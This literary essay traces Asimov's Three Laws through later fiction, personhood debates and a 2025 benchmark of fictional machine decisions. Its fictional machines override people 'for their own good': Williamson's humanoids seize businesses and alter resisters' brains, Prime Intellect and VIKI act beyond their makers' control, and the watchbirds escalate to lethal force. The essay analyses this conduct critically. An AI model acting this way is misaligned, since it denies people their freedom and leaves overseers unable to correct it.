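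This ending is awkward for anyone who reads the story as an allegory of American slavery. Blum thinks the anniversary invites readers to see Andrew as representing African American slaves, but he asks whether the ending would then mean that they are free after two centuries, but dead. He prefers to read the story as being about what separates any slave from full humanity. That reading fits the courtroom scenes well but the ending less well, since emancipated slaves did not have to give up a longer life than their masters had.

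### Elvex dreams of a different law

"Robot Dreams" (1986) brings back Susan Calvin. Her young colleague Linda Rash has given a robot, LVX-1, a brain with an unusual design, and the robot has begun to dream. Calvin names him Elvex and questions him. He says he dreamed of robots worn out by toil and wanted them to rest. In the dream, the only law told robots to protect their own existence, and it did not mention human beings or their orders. Then a man appeared and said, "Let my people go!" Moses brings these words to Pharaoh in the Bible, and they are the refrain of a famous slave spiritual. Calvin asks who the man was. Elvex says he was the man, and she destroys him at once.

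Elvex had done nothing wrong. When he was awake he obeyed all three laws, including the one that required him to answer Calvin's questions, so he could not avoid incriminating himself. Calvin did have a reason to be afraid, because the dream suggested to her that robots have an unconscious level of mind that the laws do not control, and nobody knew what else might come out of it. She had also believed since "Little Lost Robot" that robots would resent people if the First Law did not hold them back. But in "Evidence" she was content to judge Byerley by his conduct, and by that standard Elvex was innocent.

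Blum takes Elvex's dream to show that the ranking of humans over robots is arbitrary. It isn't arbitrary for the people who designed the laws, because it keeps them safe. But it gives a robot no reason of its own to accept a lower place, and Elvex seems to recognize this in his dream.

### Do the robots meet the criteria for persons?

Two studies have compared Asimov's robots with definitions of a person. Dewan (2021), in *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, uses six criteria that come from the philosophers Mary Anne Warren and Susan Leigh Anderson:

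- sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, usually including pleasure and pain;
- emotionality, the capacity to feel happy, sad, angry or loving;
- reason, the capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems;
- the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics;
- self-awareness, a concept of oneself as an individual or as a member of a group;
- moral agency, the capacity to regulate one's actions by moral principles.

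| Robot | What Dewan finds |
|---|---|
| Andrew, "The Bicentennial Man" | Meets all six, if the built-in laws count as moral agency |
| Robbie, "Robbie" | Shows pleasure, hurt feelings and attachment, but communicates only by gesture |
| Speedy, "Runaround" | Barely meets sentience, emotionality, communication and self-awareness |
| Herbie, the mind-reader of "Liar!" | Clearly sentient and emotional, but the laws limit his reasoning and what he can say |
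| Nestor 10, "Little Lost Robot" | Shows anger and pride, reasons cleverly and persuades other robots |
| Cutie, "Reason" | Aware, easily annoyed and persuasive, but reasons badly |

Some of Dewan's judgements are harsh. Cutie works on a space station, refuses to believe that two human engineers assembled him, and founds a religion around the station's power generator. Dewan marks him down for ignoring the evidence the engineers show him, but many people ignore evidence against their beliefs, and we still consider them persons. Dewan also counts it against Andrew that he does not speak colloquially and has trouble reading a map, but the same is true of many people visiting a foreign city.

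Moral agency is the most doubtful of the six. If following a built-in law is enough, then even the antique robots of "Runaround" are moral agents. If not, Andrew has to qualify through the choices the laws leave open to him, such as his decision to die. The list also leaves out self-motivated activity, meaning activity that is fairly independent of genetic or direct outside control, which Warren includes in another list that Dewan quotes. A robot that has to obey every passer-by would find this the hardest criterion to meet, so without it Asimov's robots look more like persons.

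Googe uses two other measures, self-awareness and the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Robbie cannot speak, so he would fail the test. Yet he sulks when Gloria, the little girl he looks after, accuses him unfairly, and he asks her for the story of Cinderella. He seems to Googe much more of a person than Speedy, a later and more advanced model who can talk. In these stories, then, a more advanced robot is not always more like a person.

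Googe also finds that *I, Robot* almost never questions how people treat the robots. However well Robbie meets criteria for personhood, this doesn't protect him. Gloria insists that he "was a person just like you and me", but her parents send him back to the factory. She gets him back but loses him again years later, when talking robots have made him obsolete and most governments have banned robots on Earth. In another story, the company dismantles old robots and reuses or destroys their brains.

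Clifford Simak, an American journalist who also wrote science fiction, gave his robots more independence than Asimov did. Dewan finds that three of them meet all six criteria. Jenkins, in the novel *City*, serves one family for generations and eventually takes charge of an Earth that most humans have left. In "All the Traps of Earth" (1960), Richard Daniel has served a family for six hundred years. When its last member dies, the law requires that his memories be erased, so he runs away on a spaceship. The captain demands to know who owns him, and Richard Daniel refuses to answer, although he feels it is improper for a robot to refuse. One of Asimov's robots would have had to answer, whether or not it felt the same way.

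The third is Albert in "How-2" (1954), a robot that Gordon Knight assembles from a kit he receives by mistake. Albert builds more robots and regards them as his children. When the manufacturer sues to get them all back, he builds a team of robot lawyers. They help Knight's human lawyer argue that robots have free will, can reason and can reproduce, and that Knight has therefore liberated Albert rather than stolen him. The judge reluctantly agrees. Simak thus wrote a court case over robot freedom twenty-two years before Andrew's, and its outcome promises freedom to robots in general. Albert and Richard Daniel both go on serving humans, although they are able to stop. After the ruling, Albert assures Knight that he will never have to worry about anything again, and Richard Daniel ends up helping the people of a poor planet because they need him.

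Dewan's comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two writers. He chose the Simak works partly because they contain some of Simak's most detailed robots, while four of his six Asimov stories are early puzzles about malfunctions or odd behaviour. He does not test Daneel and Giskard, who work out their own moral rule over a long novel and would surely do better than Speedy.

### What changed between 1940 and 1986

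Asimov's robots had feelings from the start, but the early plots seldom depended on what the robots wanted. "Robbie" is about Gloria's loss of her robot friend, and it ends happily when she gets him back. "The Bicentennial Man" follows Andrew throughout, and the plot depends on what he wants. This change came late in Asimov's career. Only two years earlier, in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", he had presented robots that judge themselves to be human as a threat, whereas Andrew is the hero of his story and makes much the same claim.

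Asimov also came to think that people have duties to robots. In an essay that Dewan quotes, he drew up "Laws of Humanics" to match the Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, people must not harm robots or let them come to harm, and must give orders that preserve robots. But people may give an order that destroys a robot if sparing it would cause humans harm or even discomfort.

The ranking of the laws did not change. Andrew wins his freedom in court but still has to obey two bullies in the street, and Elvex escapes the Second Law only in a dream. People also still decided what robots could have. Andrew needs the help of three generations of the Martin family and a politician, while Calvin alone decides what happens to Elvex. Dewan concludes that Asimov accepted robots as persons only to the extent that they became like humans. This is right about Andrew's last years, but the judge who freed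 him considered only his mind. Even Daneel and Giskard, who reason their way past the First Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985), do so for humanity's sake and ask for nothing for robots.

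## How did the First Law become a convention for other writers?

Other writers began alluding to Asimov's laws in the 1940s. By the 1980s a screenwriter could have an android recite the First Law without naming Asimov. The law became a convention in the limited sense that many readers now expected a robot to be harmless unless something had gone wrong. Writers could satisfy that expectation, violate it or make fun of it, and plenty of fictional robots still killed people.

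An early possible reference to the laws appears in Lester del Rey's story "Though Dreamers Die" (1944), which mentions "the mandatory form that would force built-in unquestioning obedience from the robot". Clarke quotes the phrase to show how quickly the laws caught on, but it is weak evidence on its own. Unquestioning obedience is the Second Law without its exception for orders that conflict with the First, so a robot built that way would hit a child if someone told it to. Del Rey's later story "A Code for Sam" (1966) refers to the laws explicitly, taking "The Three Laws of Asenion's Robots" from old science fiction as the basis for an experimental code of robot ethics. "Asenion" was a magazine's misprint of Asimov's name, and Asimov had already used it in *The Caves of Steel* as a term for robots that have the laws.

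Asimov believed his influence went well beyond such references. In a passage Clarke quotes, he wrote that many writers of robot stories never quote the laws but "take them for granted, and expect the readers to do the same". His claim is hard to test, because a writer who silently assumes the First Law may produce the same story as one who just wants a friendly robot.

### Telling a borrowing from a coincidence

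*Mirror Friend, Mirror Foe*, a novel by Robert Asprin and George Takei, names Asimov's First Law as part of any robot's programming, which proves that they borrowed it from him. Other borrowings fit Asimov's description. The 1960s German television series *Raumpatrouille* based an episode called "Guardians of the Law" on the Three Laws without mentioning where they came from.

A harmless robot in a story is not enough to show the First Law's influence, because magazines were printing stories about such robots before 1941. The SF Encyclopedia lists David H. Keller's "The Psychophonic Nurse" (1928), whose mechanical nurse is a cooperative servant but no substitute for a mother, and Eando Binder's "The Robot Aliens" (1935), whose machines come in peace and are abused. In "The Lost Machine" (1932), which Clarke quotes, John Wyndham called man and machine "natural complements". Asimov thought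 his laws had encouraged stories about lovable robots, and his favourite example was *Star Wars*.

Harmless robots did not become the norm either. The SF Encyclopedia says that most robot stories of the 1950s involve some confrontation between people and machines, and connects this with the distrust of technology that followed the atomic bomb. Robots kill people or try to in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) and Algis Budrys's "First to Serve" (1954). Budrys's story appeared in *Astounding*, where Asimov had published the laws twelve years earlier.

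The best evidence that the First Law became a convention comes from readers. *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Sawyer, 1991) reports that readers of Sawyer's novel *Golden Fleece* kept asking him about the laws, which they believed were guiding real research into artificial intelligence. He told them that the laws were "cute suggestions" that had made for some interesting puzzle stories. His readers had come to think of the laws as standard, so a writer who left them out now had to explain why.

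### Robots that promise to be safe

Many of the borrowings use the First Law to reassure someone. In the American film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a spaceship's crew visits a planet where the scientist Dr Morbius lives with his daughter and Robby, a robot he built. Robby cannot harm people, and an order to do so causes a conflict that makes him lock up. The studio's posters, however, showed him as a monster carrying an unconscious woman, a scene that is not in the film.

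Asimov was delighted with Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet*, and noted that he seemed to follow the Three Laws. The film probably borrowed the idea from Asimov, since Robby locks up when ordered to harm a human, and Asimov's robots break down in the same way. The rule also matters to the plot. Near the end, Robby refuses to kill an invisible monster because he recognises it as an extension of Morbius's mind. He protects a creature without even a human shape, whereas Asimov's Solarians taught their robots to count too few beings as human.

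The wording in *Aliens* (1986) is much closer to Asimov's. When Ripley, the heroine, discovers that her colleague Bishop is an android, he tells her it is impossible for him to harm or "by omission of action, allow to be harmed, a human being". This covers both clauses of the First Law, and he describes it as a built-in constraint. He doesn't mention the other two laws.

Ripley has good reason to be suspicious, because in the earlier film *Alien* (1979) the android Ash served on her ship under a secret order that cancelled every other priority, presumably including any that protected the crew. She cannot inspect Bishop's brain, and an android with secret orders like Ash's could say the same sentence.

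Because the First Law protects every human, it also protects villains. At the end of the video game *Mega Man 7*, the robot hero is about to kill the mad scientist Dr Wily, who reminds him of the First Law. In the Japanese original, Mega Man lowers his weapon and says nothing. In the English version, he declares that he is "more than a robot" and tries again, until Wily's collapsing fortress stops him. The English version thus turns a built-in constraint into a rule that a sufficiently angry robot can ignore. In the television series *Babylon 5*, the telepath Alfred Bester puts a version of the laws into the mind of a human, Garibaldi, to stop him from harming Bester. This version protects only Bester, who has no interest in protecting humanity.

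### Robots that should not be able to kill

Once an audience believes that robots cannot kill, a writer can frighten it with one that does. In "The Robots of Death", a *Doctor Who* serial from 1977, the robots have three laws much like Asimov's, yet one seems to have taken part in a murder. This premise resembles Asimov's detective novels about Elijah Baley. But the murder methods that Baley worries about in *The Naked Sun* leave the First Law intact and rely on what the robots don't know, whereas in the serial a roboticist has reprogrammed the robots to get round the laws.

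This solution is more alarming than anything Baley proposes, because telling a reprogrammed robot that its victim will die does no good, while a robot that is merely ignorant can be told more. The solution would also have been harder to write for Asimov's later robots, whose brains will not work without the laws. Other writers mostly treated the laws as removable. By the time of the video game *Borderlands 2*, this idea had become so familiar that enemy robots simply announce "First law disabled" before they attack.

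### Robots as puzzles

Other borrowings follow Asimov in working out what a robot will do when its laws conflict. The game *Robot City* (1995) gives this task to the player, who controls Derec, one of only two humans in a city of robots. The other has been murdered, and suspicion falls on Derec because robots cannot kill. He has to use the laws to investigate. A robot with orders to keep him out of a room will refuse if he just asks to enter, but it will let him in if he says that the murderer is chasing him. Even if he is lying, the robot has to act on its belief that turning him away would let him come to harm.

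In a story from the collection *Halo: Evolutions*, the conflict has a grimmer solution. Mo Ye, the artificial intelligence that runs a warship, needs to destroy herself before enemy aliens can learn the location of Earth from her ship. She can't do it while a living man is aboard, and is free to act only after the aliens kill him. She has no equivalent of the Zeroth Law, under which the danger to Earth would have outweighed one life.

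The Japanese animated series *Time of Eve* (2008–2009), written and directed by Yasuhiro Yoshiura, uses such puzzles to show what androids feel. Rikuo, a schoolboy, finds that his family's android Sammy has been secretly visiting a café that forbids treating people and androids differently. His friend Masaki has him recite the Three Laws and points out that none forbids lying. Sammy lies to Rikuo about where she goes, though she obeys her orders at home and wants to make the family happy.

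Masaki's robot, Tex, comforted him as a child while his parents were separating. His father, an anti-robot campaigner, overheard them and ordered Tex never to speak again. Masaki was told that Tex had broken down, and he grew up feeling that the robot had failed him. Years later an android threatens Masaki, and Tex speaks because the First Law overrides the father's order. While the danger lasts, Tex can also tell Masaki what he has been unable to say for years.

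Tex can stay silent only because he has a narrow idea of harm. The order took away Masaki's main source of comfort when he badly needed it, and the mind-reading robot in Asimov's "Liar!" would have counted that as an injury. If Tex had understood harm that way, the First Law would have required him to speak from the start. His idea of harm is closer to that of most of Asimov's robots, who look for physical danger.

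### Jokes about the laws

Parody is good evidence of a convention, because a joke about a rule works only if the audience knows the rule. Asimov made one of the early jokes himself. In "Risk" (1955), Gerald Black, the physicist who swore at Nestor 10, draws up three laws for Susan Calvin to follow. She must first protect the robot with all her heart, then serve the company, and may give "passing consideration to a human being" if the first two laws allow it. In the film *Repo Man* (1984), a car repossessor's code forbids him to harm any vehicle or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

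The American writer John Sladek parodied Asimov less affectionately in "Broot Force" (1972), which he presented as the work of "I-Click As-I-Move". The robots in the story follow "Three Laws of Robish" identical to Asimov's, but they find logical loopholes in them, usually with bloody results. Asimov's plots also depend on loopholes, but a character like Powell or Calvin generally closes them in time.

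In Sladek's novel *Roderick* (1980), the hero is the first intelligent robot, but hardly anyone believes it. People take him for a disturbed child and send him to school, where a priest who likes philosophical science fiction tries to cure him of his supposed delusion by having him read Asimov. Roderick responds with a long list of inconsistencies in the Three Laws and the rest of Asimov's work, and the priest eventually goes mad. This reverses the ending of "Liar!", in which Calvin destroys a robot by confronting him with a contradiction.

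Terry Pratchett jokes about the First Law by adding legal exceptions to it. In *The Dark Side of the Sun* (1976), a robot named Isaac explains that he may use the minimum necessary force against people if ordered to, citing the "Eleventh Law of Robotics, Clause C, As Amended". In *Going Postal* (2004), a conman learns that a golem, an artificial servant from Jewish legend, will kill him if he commits another crime. When he protests that golems may not harm people, the golem completes the rule, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority."

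These amendments undo Asimov's ranking. He put the ban on injury above obedience so that nobody could use a robot as a weapon, and Pratchett's exceptions let an authorized person do so. The SF Encyclopedia calls the golem's version "highly plausible". Sawyer gives a reason to agree, since armed forces fund much robotics research and want machines that can harm the enemy. David Langford makes the same point more bluntly in his mock laws of 1985. His robot spares "authorized Government personnel" and kills intruders, and it defends itself with lethal weapons "because a robot is bloody expensive". Speedy's manufacturer also strengthened his Third Law because he was expensive.

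### Asimov's name as an ordinary word

Some writers use Asimov's name for the constraint. In Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983), "asimov circuits", with a small *a*, fail to restrain a murderous robot. The role-playing game *Paranoia* has asimov circuits too, and a robot without working ones has "gone Frankenstein", a reference to the fear that Asimov wanted to answer. In Alastair Reynolds's *Century Rain*, robots that follow the laws are "Asimov compliant", and some of the others carry a crossed-out A as a warning.

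The word's meaning changed as it spread. In John Barnes's novel *A Million Open Doors*, an artificial intelligence that refuses to help someone break into another computer illegally is called "Asimoved". Asimov's laws don't forbid crime, so one of his robots would have had to help unless it thought somebody would be harmed.

### Laws that other writers added

Several writers thought three laws were too few. Lyuben Dilov, a Bulgarian novelist, added a fourth in *Icarus's Way* (1974), under which a robot must establish its identity as a robot in all cases. He explained that this ended designers' expensive habit of making robots look as human as possible, and the misunderstandings that resulted. Asimov's laws include no such requirement. Under Dilov's law, Stephen Byerley in "Evidence" would have had to admit before the election that he was a robot, if he was one.

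Dilov's compatriot Nikola Kesarovski saw a further gap. In "The Fifth Law of Robotics" (1983), investigators find that a murder victim died from the hug of a robot that looked human and did not know that it was a robot. Kesarovski's law is "A robot must know it is a robot". A robot that thinks it has human arms has no reason to expect a hug to crush somebody's ribs, and Baley had already pointed out that a robot can avoid only the harm it knows about. This explains the killing better than the idea that the robot never applied the Three Laws to itself because they are addressed to robots. Asimov's laws are not a written code, and they work inside a robot whether or not it thinks about them. Dilov's law also needs Kesarovski's, since a robot that doesn't know it is a robot cannot tell anyone that it is one.

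The Chinese writer Tong Enzheng proposed that a robot may not fall in love. The SF Encyclopedia records this rule but does not give his reason for it. The rule would fill one gap by preventing favouritism. The First Law protects every human equally, but a robot in love might rescue one person and leave three strangers to drown.

Harry Harrison's addition gives robots something to want. In "The Fourth Law of Robotics" (1989), which he wrote for a collection in Asimov's honour, robots have become so lifelike that they share the urge of living things to reproduce. The new law requires them to do so as long as this does not interfere with the other three. It therefore ranks last, and anyone could stop a robot from having offspring by telling it not to. Simak's Albert, who built his robot children without any law, was better off. (Roger MacBride Allen later rewrote the three laws and added a fourth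 of his own.)

### A count of machine decisions

A survey of what fictional machines do might show how far the convention reached. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) collected many of these machines' decisions, though its purpose was to provide test questions for robots controlled by language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or an artificial intelligence makes an ethical or unethical decision, and then to recall each decision. For each one, the model described the situation and what the machine did, and made up better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works, 95 of which are scientific books.

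Sermanet and colleagues also gave a language model the Three Laws as written instructions. With the laws, the model agreed with human judges on 91.0% of the answers on which the judges were unanimous. When the researchers told it to swap good and bad, agreement fell to 70.9%. Nobody could have persuaded Speedy to abandon the laws, but the model in this experiment had them only as text to consult.

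The machines in the original works did much worse, with only 21.2% of their decisions matching the human judgements. This figure covers a small part of the collection, because three people judged the answers to 51 questions and the researchers counted only answers on which all three agreed. If each question contributed at most one original decision, the figure must be seven acceptable decisions out of 33.

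Those questions came from only six works: *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*. Machines kill people in at least three of them. *Superintelligence* is a 2014 nonfiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its machine that turns everything into paperclips is a thought experiment. The figure covers a handful of famous machines and is weak evidence about science fiction as a whole.

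The language model also relied on its training rather than the texts themselves, and it made some errors. In one, Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, launches a nuclear attack to preserve the planet's future. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge such errors and argue that a test question need not match the original script. That is reasonable for a test, but the errors make the collection a poor record of what writers wrote.

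A language model also classified the reasons for bad decisions at 13,058 moments in 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), sacrificing some people's interests for a greater total good (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Asimov's robots have all three problems, but any machine that follows orders might too, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence.

The method would miss most harmless robots anyway, because it collects decisions, and a robot with a working First Law never has to decide whether to hurt anyone. The method might include Robbie snatching Gloria from the path of the tractor, but not the time he spends playing with her.

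## What happens when robots protect people from everything?

A robot can never finish carrying out the inaction clause, because somebody is always at some risk. People cut themselves on kitchen knives, slip in the bath and crash their cars. A robot that knows this and stands by has allowed them to come to harm through inaction. The clause sets no level of risk below which the robot may ignore a danger, and ordering the robot not to intervene does not help, because the First Law takes priority over obeying orders.

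"Harm" can also be defined more broadly. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" counted hurt feelings as injuries. A robot using that definition has to prevent disappointment, boredom and grief, so it cannot leave people free to fall in love or sit an exam.

Asimov's robots mostly don't overprotect people, because they give little weight to slight dangers and a firm order can outweigh them. This works less well for machines that look after many people, because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each car journey carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. A robot with one owner might let him drive, but a network of robots responsible for ten million people who each drive once a day should expect ten deaths a day.

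### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

Jack Williamson (1908–2006), an American who had sold science fiction since 1928, imagined such a network in "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding* published in July 1947. His main character, Underhill, sells "mechanicals", unthinking robots that do menial jobs, in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home he finds a new competing shop run by small black robots that call themselves humanoids and are far more advanced than anything he stocks. At home he learns that his wife has taken in a lodger, a mysterious old man named Sledge.

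The humanoids follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They offer their services free, and by the next day they are all over town, replacing police officers and bank tellers. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) explains that property owners sign over everything they have in return for lifelong service. Underhill refuses, so he goes bankrupt, and a bank that the humanoids now run seizes his business.

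The humanoids then forbid suicide and one everyday activity after another. Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She may not drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents. She may not even read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

The ban on novels shows that the humanoids count unhappiness as harm. But their protection makes some people miserable, and more protection would only make it worse, so the humanoids operate on these people's brains. After the operation, a person who used to resist no longer wants to, and may not remember having resisted.

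Sledge turns out to be their inventor. Sixty years earlier, on the planet Wing IV, he discovered a force called rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that destroyed the planet. In his grief he built the humanoids to help humanity, and he made sure that nobody could exploit them. The safeguards that kept generals from turning them into weapons probably also made them hard for him to correct. He and Underhill aim a rhodomagnetic beam at Wing IV, from which the humanoids are spreading to every inhabited planet, but the attack fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for an operation, and he comes back with no memory of his former life and declares that he is happy. They drive Underhill home, where he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

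Stoddard argues that the Prime Directive makes the same basic points as the Three Laws. It does not mention self-preservation, but the humanoids preserve themselves anyway, because a destroyed humanoid cannot guard anybody. Asimov's Machines reason similarly in "The Evitable Conflict". But the two sets of rules differ more than Stoddard allows, because the Prime Directive contains no ban on injuring people. Cutting into a healthy brain against the patient's will looks like an injury, so one of Asimov's robots would at least face a conflict before doing it. A humanoid has only the duty to guard people from harm, and if misery counts as harm, that duty justifies the operation.

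### Was Williamson answering Asimov?

Stoddard calls the story a "cautionary response" to Asimov's vision of robots as ideal servants. In his political reading, Asimov's robots resemble government agencies as American liberals of the period saw them, faithful servants of the voters, while the humanoids resemble the same agencies as conservatives saw them, taking away people's freedom in the name of their welfare. This fits the events in Two Rivers well, where a single organisation ends up running every business. But Stoddard's main example from Asimov is "The Evitable Conflict", which appeared in June 1950, three years after Williamson's story.

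Williamson gave a different account of the idea's origin in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), which printed conversations from the mid-1980s. He recalled writing the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations. He felt that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could endure gravity and temperatures that would hurt a man. Rereading the fragment, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

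Much later he noticed a more personal source. He had spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of a door. His mother feared scorpions, mountain lions, kidnappers and the bulls that fought outside. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it long after he needed to get out and crawl. He understood her reasons, since the floor was mud and there were scorpions on it, but he was left with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection" and anger at people he could not hate because he loved them.

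Williamson does not mention the Three Laws when he explains the story's origins. He also says that he wrote it without consulting Campbell, so Campbell cannot have commissioned it as a reply to the laws he had helped to frame. Williamson may still have had Asimov in mind, since McCaffery did not ask about this and Williamson was looking back some forty years. He very probably knew the laws, because he regularly sold stories to Campbell's magazine, which had been printing Asimov's robot stories since 1941, and knew many of its writers. But his account gives him enough other reasons to write the story, and the crib explains why the humanoids are so hard to hate, which a quarrel with Asimov would not.

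### A happy ending that nobody can trust

Campbell accepted "With Folded Hands" and suggested that Williamson look into Joseph Rhine's research on supposed psychic powers at Duke University. The sequel ran in *Astounding* in the spring of 1948 and came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. About ninety years after the events in Two Rivers, the humanoids reach the planet of a physicist named Clay Forester. They forbid tobacco, alcohol and solitude, since a person alone might have an accident. When Forester's wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that makes her happy by wiping out her mind.

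Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers and sets out for Wing IV to change or remove the Prime Directive. He gains powers of his own, but finds they do not work for destructive or hateful purposes. The humanoids defeat him and alter his mind. He wakes up thirty years later, cured of his resentment, and no longer sees any reason to resist them.

According to the SF Encyclopedia, Williamson relented somewhat in *The Humanoids*, and Campbell may have suggested its ending. Williamson confirmed to McCaffery that Campbell came up with the idea of an ending based on psychic powers. But he had not meant to relent; he intended the humanoids to master these powers and brainwash everyone, and he wanted to tell this tragedy from the viewpoint of people "who had been brainwashed into thinking they were happy". He saw about fifty newspaper reviews, and no two reviewers read the ending the same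 way. Stoddard also leaves open whether the novel's apparent approval of the humanoids is sincere or grimly ironic. Williamson considered "With Folded Hands" his most successful story and the novel's ending a partial failure.

The reviewers' confusion is understandable, because Forester would feel equally content whether the humanoids had corrected his mistake or destroyed his judgement. His contentment doesn't show which they did. Sledge's happiness is no better as evidence, but Underhill knew him before the operation and can see what he has lost. By the end of *The Humanoids*, even the leader of the rebels is an enthusiast, and the characters who could have objected no longer want to. The reader therefore has no witness like Underhill, which is the main reason the sequel seems softer.

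### Machines that prevent murder

The humanoids keep finding new harms to guard people from. *Watchbird*, a black comedy from February 1953 by the American writer Robert Sheckley, is about flying machines that patrol cities to stop murders and keep adding to the list of things they protect. The watchbirds detect the brain waves and glandular changes of someone about to kill and stun him with an electric shock.

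Some killers show no such signs, so these detectors alone would prevent only about seventy per cent of murders. The engineers add learning circuits, which let the watchbirds recognise new kinds of murder that fit a built-in definition. The definition covers any violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles or otherwise stops "the functions of a living organism". Each watchbird passes on what it learns to all the others.

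At first the scheme works. A watchbird knocks down a thief who is about to shoot a grocer, and another kills a hired gunman who feels nothing as he takes aim. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse and a hunter aiming at a deer. The watchbirds are applying the definition correctly, since it refers to living organisms, not specifically to people.

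The watchbirds keep broadening the definition. One gives an old man a mild shock for trying to swat a fly, and he dies. Another mistakes a surgeon's first incision for an attack and drives him off, and the patient dies. When one manufacturer begins switching its watchbirds off, the rest conclude that watchbirds must be alive too and stop coming in for repairs. By the same reasoning they treat cars as alive, and a tired driver is not allowed to turn off his engine. Eventually they decide that the Earth is an organism and stop farmers from ploughing it.

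Famine follows, but the watchbirds ignore it because starvation is an act of omission. Their duty is therefore narrower than Asimov's inaction clause, which would have required them to feed people. Because they count swatting flies as murder, they conclude that murder has increased enormously since their patrols began. They infer that mild shocks have failed and start shocking to kill.

Macintyre, an engineer, proposes telling the watchbirds that some acts that look like murder are not. His employer, Gelsen, answers that people would first have to know exactly what murder is, and "if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds". Gelsen is right that Macintyre's list of exceptions would have no end, but he overstates his case, because a country with a perfect definition of murder would still have murderers. The government instead has armoured machines called Hawks built to hunt down the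 watchbirds, and leaves out restricting circuits to save time. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers there are other living organisms to kill.

### Protecting people from death, and humanity from itself

The watchbirds fail partly because a few thousand machines cannot guard every blade of grass. The guardian in Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, has all the power it needs. Prime Intellect, a supercomputer that follows the Three Laws, discovers a quirk of physics that lets it rewrite reality. It uses this power to make everyone immortal and grant nearly every wish.

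Prime Intellect interprets the First Law as permitting temporary harm that a person has chosen. Some six hundred years later Caroline, the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, uses this to die in elaborate and painful ways as a sport. Under an agreement called a Death Contract, she can choose as much pain as she likes, and Prime Intellect leaves her in danger until the instant of death. It then restores her completely, and she cannot choose to stay dead.

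This protection covers only humans. Caroline learns that Prime Intellect has destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity. She seeks out Lawrence, its creator, and finds that he has no more control over it than Sledge had over the humanoids. Unlike Sledge, she succeeds, and forces Prime Intellect to undo what it has done. She and Lawrence are then young again on an Earth with no other people. They have children, and both eventually die.

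The film *I, Robot* (2004) began as a script by Jeff Vintar that had nothing to do with Asimov, and Vintar added the Three Laws when the studio decided to use Asimov's title. In Chicago in 2035, a computer called VIKI concludes that people will cause their own extinction unless someone restrains them. She sends robots into the streets to impose a curfew and reprograms them so that they can ignore the laws when a person is hostile. Her reasoning is that of the Zeroth Law, and her tyranny differs from that of Williamson's humanoids, who care too much about each person, because she will sacrifice some people to save the rest.

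The detective who destroys her, Del Spooner, distrusts robots because one of them saved his life. It pulled him from a car crash and let a twelve-year-old girl drown because he was more likely to survive. He has felt guilty ever since. The inaction clause required the robot to save both, which it could not do, and the clause has no rule for choosing between them.

### Would a better rule have stopped them?

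The simplest fix is to delete the inaction clause, as the engineers did in "Little Lost Robot". That would stop all four plots. The humanoids would let Underhill's wife cook, and the watchbirds would have nothing to do. Prime Intellect would not have to keep anyone alive who had not asked for it, and VIKI could not argue that leaving people alone amounts to letting them die. But robots would also be free to watch a swimmer drown, and the falling-weight loophole that alarmed Susan Calvin would be open. Under the Second Law, a swimmer who can shout could still order a robot to pull her out, but a baby or an unconscious person could not.

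Another repair would let people consent to risks. Underhill's wife could then cook and read, and Underhill could refuse an operation. The surgeon in "Watchbird" could keep operating if his patient agreed. Driving is a harder case, because drivers also endanger pedestrians who haven't agreed to the risk. Consent doesn't answer VIKI's argument either, because wars kill people who never consented to them. The famine in "Watchbird" would still happen, because the watchbirds also protect fish and wheat, which can't consent.

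A guardian that can alter brains can also make people consent. After his operation, Sledge would presumably agree to anything the humanoids proposed, so a robot would have to disregard consent from anyone whose mind robots had changed. People with unaltered minds can also be deceived, as when Caroline uses a Death Contract and persuasion to trick an old enemy into torturing herself into psychosis. Prime Intellect at least refuses to let anyone die permanently. If it also accepted consent to permanent death, people who were tired of living after six centuries could die, but so could people who would have changed their minds by the next morning.

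Limiting the definition of harm to physical injury would give Underhill's wife her novels back and remove the humanoids' reason for operating on people who are merely unhappy. But the kitchen would stay locked, and the people of Two Rivers still couldn't have the adventures they read about. The other three plots would hardly change, because the watchbirds' definition already covers only physical violence, Prime Intellect is preventing death, and VIKI is preventing extinction. A robot using the narrower definition would also ignore a great deal of suffering, as Tex did in *Time of Eve* when he kept silent beside an unhappy child.

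The repairs work better together, as a single rule that requires a robot to rescue people only from serious physical danger they have not knowingly accepted. Such a robot would let Underhill's wife cook and would still save the drowning swimmer, which is roughly what people expect of a lifeguard. Somebody would have to decide which dangers are serious, as lifeguards do every day. The rule would not stop VIKI, because she protects people from dangers that other people impose on them.

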